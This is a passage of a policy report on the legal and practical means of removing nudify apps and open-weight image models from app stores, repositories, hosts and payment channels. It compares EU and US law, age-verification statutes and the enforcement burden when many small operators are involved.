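Widely used models are also hard to remove because companies build products around them. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They warned that removing the models after adoption would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs had a reason to stress the difficulty because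 they were arguing for restrictions, but their claim is plausible. A company that has adapted a model to its own data and built several products on it would have to test a replacement in each one. A government could at least order a company like Airbnb to start removing a model, but it can't send an order to every hobbyist who has a copy of the same file.

### Conditions set before release

Nobody can recall a popular model once its weights are public, so the most effective conditions apply before publication. A developer can release the model in stages, first running it on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. It can then give the weights to a few outside testers and publish them only if satisfied with the results. The developer can stop at any stage before publication.

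Giving the weights to selected testers is risky because a single leak is enough for the developer to lose control of them. If 1,000 approved researchers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the formula above gives a 63% chance that at least one does. With 50 researchers, the chance is about 5%. A developer that wants to keep control should either choose a very small group or let testers use the model without giving them the weights.

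Licence terms work best on people who have something to lose. A large company that builds a product on an open model will normally read the licence and avoid the uses it bans, and a host can delete modified versions that breach the licence. But a licence is unlikely to deter someone who makes fake nudes at home, and the developer would probably never find out. The developer must also be willing to enforce the terms, since the licence doesn't oblige it to sue anyone.

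Users can remove a filter that isn't part of the weights, so a developer that wants a more durable safeguard has to change the model itself. The developer can leave sexual images or dangerous technical material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or use newer methods meant to prevent later training from restoring a banned ability. Research in 2025 and 2026 has generally found that people with the weights can undo these safeguards with a modest amount of further training, although leaving material out of the training data has held up better than training a model to refuse.

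A safeguard in a model's weights may make a host's enforcement more effective even if people can undo it. The image-editing models that AI Forensics tested could undress someone from a single photo without an adapter, so deleting adapters would have made no difference. If the developers had kept that ability out of the original weights, most users would have had to find an adapter that restored it. A host can remove such an adapter before many people have downloaded it, but it is too late to do that with a popular base model.

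## Whether the law can reach many small store operators

Hugging Face and Civitai are companies with staff and bank accounts, so a government knows where to send an order. An F-Droid repository may belong to one anonymous volunteer. If the law can't reach such volunteers, the premise that a regulator can't make anyone else in the chain act would be true of repositories, at least until Google's installation checks cover them.

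The law can fail to reach small store operators because a statute leaves them out, or because an authority can't find them or collect a fine. A legislature can fix the first problem by redrafting the statute, but that won't identify who runs an anonymous repository.

### Duties on European hosts and platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which Berlin's data protection commissioner used against DeepSeek, larger services have more duties. The strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission has designated as very large because at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use them each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission enforces the Act against these services, which include Apple's App Store and Google Play, and national authorities enforce it against the rest. Aptoide would have too few users to qualify as very large even if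 all of them lived in the EU.

Very large services must assess and reduce the risks they create. On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on nudify apps began to apply, the Commission asked Google Play, the App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Among other things, it asked how they stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal ones. A volunteer who runs a repository of 15 apps has no comparable duty to assess risks.

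Even the smallest hosting services must give people a way to report illegal content and must decide what to do about each report. A host that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are exempt from the extra duties of online platforms, such as running an internal appeals system. They still couldn't ignore a complaint about a nudify app that a user had uploaded.

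A volunteer's repository may escape even this. The Act covers services that people normally provide for payment, which can include payment from advertisers, and it defines a host as someone who stores information at another person's request. A volunteer who picks some apps and copies them to a rented server is therefore a host's customer rather than a host. A regulator could instead send its report to the company that rents out the server, which has to respond. The volunteer gains little by not being a host, because a host's protection from liability doesn't cover material that people publish themselves.

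The nudification ban should make such reports harder to refuse. Apple and Google would have had to decide whether transfers of personal data to China were lawful before acting on the DeepSeek notice. But someone who reports a nudify app can attach an AI-generated photo of a clothed woman and the nude image the app made from it, and anyone at the store or the hosting company can repeat the test.

Fines are a weak threat to volunteers because the maximum under the Digital Services Act is 6% of annual worldwide turnover, which is zero for someone with no turnover. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that the Act's strongest duties bind the largest platforms, while most of the harm from sexual deepfakes is on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members,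 including about one in six of the women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. For 22 members, they found a "gateway" site that offered a nudify tool next to the politician's biography or portrait.

### What the EU's nudification ban covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Nobody may place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

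A developer can break the ban by offering a system intended to make such images, or by offering one that foreseeably and repeatably makes them without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. The second test should catch many of the supposed photo editors that undressed women when the Tech Transparency Project prompted them to. It won't catch apps that only put people in bikinis, because the ban excludes partly nude pictures in which intimate parts aren't visible.

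Whether the ban binds a store depends on two definitions in the AI Act. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, "placing on the market" means the *first* time someone makes a system available in the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain, apart from an importer, who makes it available. A developer who publishes a nudify app for European users breaks the ban, but a store that lists the app looks more like a distributor. The Act applies to distributors, but the ban doesn't mention making a system available after the first time, and the Act's detailed duties for distributors concern high-risk systems.

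The ban therefore doesn't seem to prohibit a store from listing a nudify app, which may be why the Commission approached the stores under the Digital Services Act instead. It would still be risky for a store to ignore an authority's order to withdraw the app. Euronews (2026) reports that national authorities can remove unsafe AI products from the EU market entirely, and the AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available.

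Some repository operators could break the ban directly, as importers. An importer is someone in the EU who places on the market a system that bears the name of a person or company outside the EU. Suppose a Canadian developer supplies a nudify app only in Canada, and a company in Lyon adds a copy to its public repository. The company may be the first to supply the app in the EU, in which case the ban would apply to it as it would to a developer.

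A volunteer who did the same thing would probably be outside the ban, because the Act covers supply only when it is "in the course of a commercial activity". Supplying a free app can still be commercial. A company that ran a free repository to attract customers to its paid services would presumably be covered, but a student who ran one as a hobby presumably wouldn't. Operators who take donations or show adverts are harder to classify. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines on the ban until 8 January 2027, so it could still clarify cases like these.

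The AI Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but its prohibitions still apply to them, so a nudify developer can't escape the ban by publishing the source code. When someone finds a way round an app's safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, considering how it was distributed. This makes some allowance for developers who can't recall what they have released.

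It is less certain that the nudification ban covers weights, because the ban mentions only AI systems, while the Act's definition of placing on the market mentions both systems and general-purpose models. A file of weights may therefore fall outside the ban until someone combines it with a program. A Hugging Face Space, which combines the two, looks much more like a system. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based, but this subjects them to the Act's separate rules for models, not to the ban. Shultz and colleagues recommend that the ban also cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models.

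The ban on use is also limited to "deployers", a term the Act defines to exclude anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may be committing a crime under national law, but isn't breaking the AI Act.

Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies but the lower for small and medium-sized ones, as *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out. A nudify business with three staff and €3 million in annual sales would therefore risk a fine of at most €210,000, less than a month's sales. The lower limit is meant to spare honest start-ups, but a profitable nudify developer could treat the fine as a business expense unless an authority also stopped the sales.

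The Commission says people can also enforce the ban in court, so victims needn't wait for a regulator. This helps against a developer or importer in the EU. The Act also covers foreign developers, but a judgment against an unidentified developer abroad would be as hard to enforce as a fine on DeepSeek.

### American law on tools and images

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material somebody else provided. It protects a volunteer's repository as well as Apple's store, and defeats most state-law civil claims over other people's apps. It doesn't block federal criminal charges, and Congress can override it with new duties. The TikTok law applied to anyone who distributed the app through a marketplace, however small.

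The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Platforms for user-generated content must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues contrast this with EU law, which sets no fixed deadline. But the American removal requirement covers only images, so a victim can't use it to have the app that made an image removed from a store or repository.

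California went further with AB 621, a state law that took effect in January 2026. It makes people liable if they knowingly facilitate, or recklessly aid or abet, the making or sharing of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. That wording can cover payment companies, web hosts and stores, whatever their size. A volunteer who kept offering a nudify app after a clear warning could also be liable, unless Section 230 prevented it.

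San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, made this kind of argument against the two largest stores on 16 July 2026. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that he sent cease-and-desist letters about eight apps in Apple's store and five on Google Play. Their makers advertised most of them as face-swapping tools. Chiu argued that the companies were "aiding and abetting" sales of unlawful deepfake pornography because they carried the apps, handled the payments and kept a share. The companies had 28 days to explain how they would comply, and the city could seek at least $25,000 per violation if they didn't.

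Google said it had removed all five. Apple removed three, began closing their developers' accounts, and told four other developers to fix their apps or have them removed, which leaves one of the eight unaccounted for. Both companies acted quickly, but these 13 apps are a small part of the problem. TechSpot also cites a Cornell and Georgetown study that tested 155 face-swap apps from the two stores and found that 70% of them, about 109, would put a face on a nude image without any technical safeguard.

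The threatened penalty probably didn't persuade the companies to act. If each app counted as one violation, the minimum penalty for 13 apps would be $325,000, a trivial sum for either company. The total could be far higher if a court counted every image or every sale, but bad publicity and the risk of a precedent may have mattered more. A single $25,000 penalty could be ruinous for a volunteer.

Chiu may have emphasised payments partly to get around Section 230. In 2025 a federal judge in California let lawsuits over casino-style apps proceed against Apple, Google and Meta, reasoning that a company isn't acting as a publisher when it processes payments. This argument wouldn't work against a repository that gives apps away, because it processes no payments. A volunteer who offered a nudify app for free might therefore have a better defence in an American court than Apple would.

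### State laws on age checks

Several states have passed laws that generally require app stores to verify a user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Utah was the first, in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months.

The Texas law defines an app store as any public website, program or other electronic service that distributes apps to users of mobile devices. The definition has no minimum size, so it appears to include F-Droid and even a repository with a dozen apps. However, a store must check someone's age when they create an account, and F-Droid has no accounts, so the law may cover F-Droid without requiring it to check anyone's age. If a court decided that F-Droid had to introduce accounts, its volunteers would have to collect the kind of personal information that the project has deliberately avoided.

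A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, about a week before it was due to take effect, because it restricted access to lawful speech of all kinds. The judge compared it to making every bookshop check its customers' ages at the door. Texas appealed. A law aimed only at apps that make fake nudes would restrict much less speech, so it would have a better chance of surviving a similar challenge.

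California's AB 1043, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, instead requires the operating system's provider to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age bracket to stores and apps. The provider doesn't have to verify the answer. The law covers desktop computers as well as phones, and as signed it made no exception for open-source systems. This worried Linux developers, because a volunteer group that publishes a free operating system could count as a provider. Penalties can reach $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

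An age signal could suit federated stores better than account checks. If the phone already holds the user's age bracket, F-Droid's client could hide adult apps without learning the user's name or keeping a record. But the client is open source, so anyone could publish a version that ignored the signal, and a 15-year-old who sets up their own phone can claim to be an adult.

### Acting against other parties

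When an operator is anonymous or abroad, an authority can turn to the companies the operator depends on. Payment companies have probably had the most effect, since their deadline led Civitai to delete every model of a real person. Most nudify apps sell subscriptions or credits, so losing card payments hurts the developer wherever the app is listed. Chiu's letters also told Apple and Google to stop processing payments for the developers. Cutting off payments has no effect on a free app in a volunteer's repository, though fewer people have a reason to maintain a nudify app that earns nothing.

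Hosting companies can take a whole site offline. Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed permanently in May 2025 after a service provider it relied on withdrew. The site also had forums on making deepfakes, so its closure affected the supply of advice as well as videos. A repository would recover more easily than a large video site, because its operator can quickly copy the files to another server and keep the same signing key.

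Governments can also seize a site's domain name. American authorities can do this to any .com address, wherever its owner lives, because an American company runs the .com registry. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized two websites that had allegedly published hundreds of thousands of fake nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot. A site's owner can move to a new address, but has to tell visitors where to find it. If a repository has mirrors, its users might not notice the seizure.

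Search engines can make the replacement harder to find, but they don't always remove sites that authorities have shut down. Shultz and colleagues found search results connecting 26 members of the European Parliament with domains that were no longer online, some of which had been seized. They want search engines to automatically drop every result for a domain once an authority has seized it. That would help victims whose names still appear next to the site's title. It would do less to stop people who already have a repository's address, which is often shared in forums and chat groups.

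Internet providers can block a site that its host refuses to take down. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexual images of women and children. Both restored access within about a month, once Grok's owner had promised better safeguards. Users could get round the blocks with a VPN, but the blocks still put pressure on the company because it wanted to operate in those countries. A volunteer who runs a small app store and earns nothing in Malaysia would have little reason to negotiate.

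Lawsuits against developers have had some success even when the developers were hard to identify. In 2024 San Francisco sued the operators of 16 undressing websites, which had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025 the city attorney's office reported that ten sites had gone offline or were no longer available in California. Private companies can sue too. TechSpot notes that Meta sued the developer of the nudify service Crush AI after more than 8,000 adverts for it appeared on Facebook and Instagram in two weeks.

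Courts can also punish users, usually for sharing images rather than making them. In September 2025 an Australian court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of prominent women online. A penalty that large might well deter other adults who share such images under their own names. But somebody has to discover the images first, and a user who makes them with a local model and shows nobody may never be caught.

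### One order or many

Suppose a regulator wants to remove one nudify app, and each operator who receives an order complies with probability *p*. If *n* repositories carry the app and their operators decide independently, the chance that every copy disappears is *p*ⁿ. The compliance rates in the table are illustrative.

| Repositories with the app | Chance that all copies go if 90% of operators comply | Chance that all copies go if 99% comply |
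|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

With 100 repositories, at least one copy will probably survive even if nearly every operator obeys. But the regulator may not need to remove every copy. If each repository has the same number of users and those users don't look elsewhere, a 90% compliance rate stops 90% of installs, however many repositories there are. If everyone who loses the app finds a remaining copy, the orders achieve almost nothing. The actual effect is probably between these extremes, and depends on how many people will add an unfamiliar repository to get one app.

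The work also increases with the number of operators. If identifying an operator, sending the evidence and dealing with objections takes 20 hours, one store takes half a working week and 100 repositories take 2,000 hours, more than a year of one person's time. The regulator can reuse much of the evidence, but it has to send a new round of orders for the next app. By contrast, it can make a single large store apply a rule to every future submission, as Chiu tried to do when he demanded recurring reviews from Apple and Google.

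A regulator could reduce the work by starting with the most popular repositories, or by going to the companies that host them. If the operators of 100 repositories rent servers from five companies, five orders might be enough. But a hosting company can't always remove one file from a customer's server, so it may suspend the whole repository, including dozens of lawful apps.

Small operators may comply more quickly than large ones. Apple and Google had the legal resources to refuse Berlin's request about DeepSeek, but a volunteer who gets an official letter has no legal department and may delete whatever it mentions. Some would probably remove a lawful image editor or close the repository to avoid the risk, much as Civitai blocked the entire UK.

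Having many store operators makes it harder for officials to remove an app, whether their reasons are good or bad. The US Justice Department got ICEBlock removed from Apple's App Store with a single request to Apple. If 20 independent repositories had carried the app, officials would have had to persuade all 20 operators, and any one of them could have kept it available by refusing.

From 2027 a government may be able to avoid these separate orders on most Android phones by asking Google to block an app's registration. It isn't clear that any current law would compel Google to do this. Google doesn't host apps that people download from independent repositories, so a report under the Digital Services Act wouldn't apply to it. It also isn't the app's developer, importer or distributor under the AI Act. To rely on Google's check, a government would probably have to pass a law placing duties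 on operating system providers, much as California has done for age signals.
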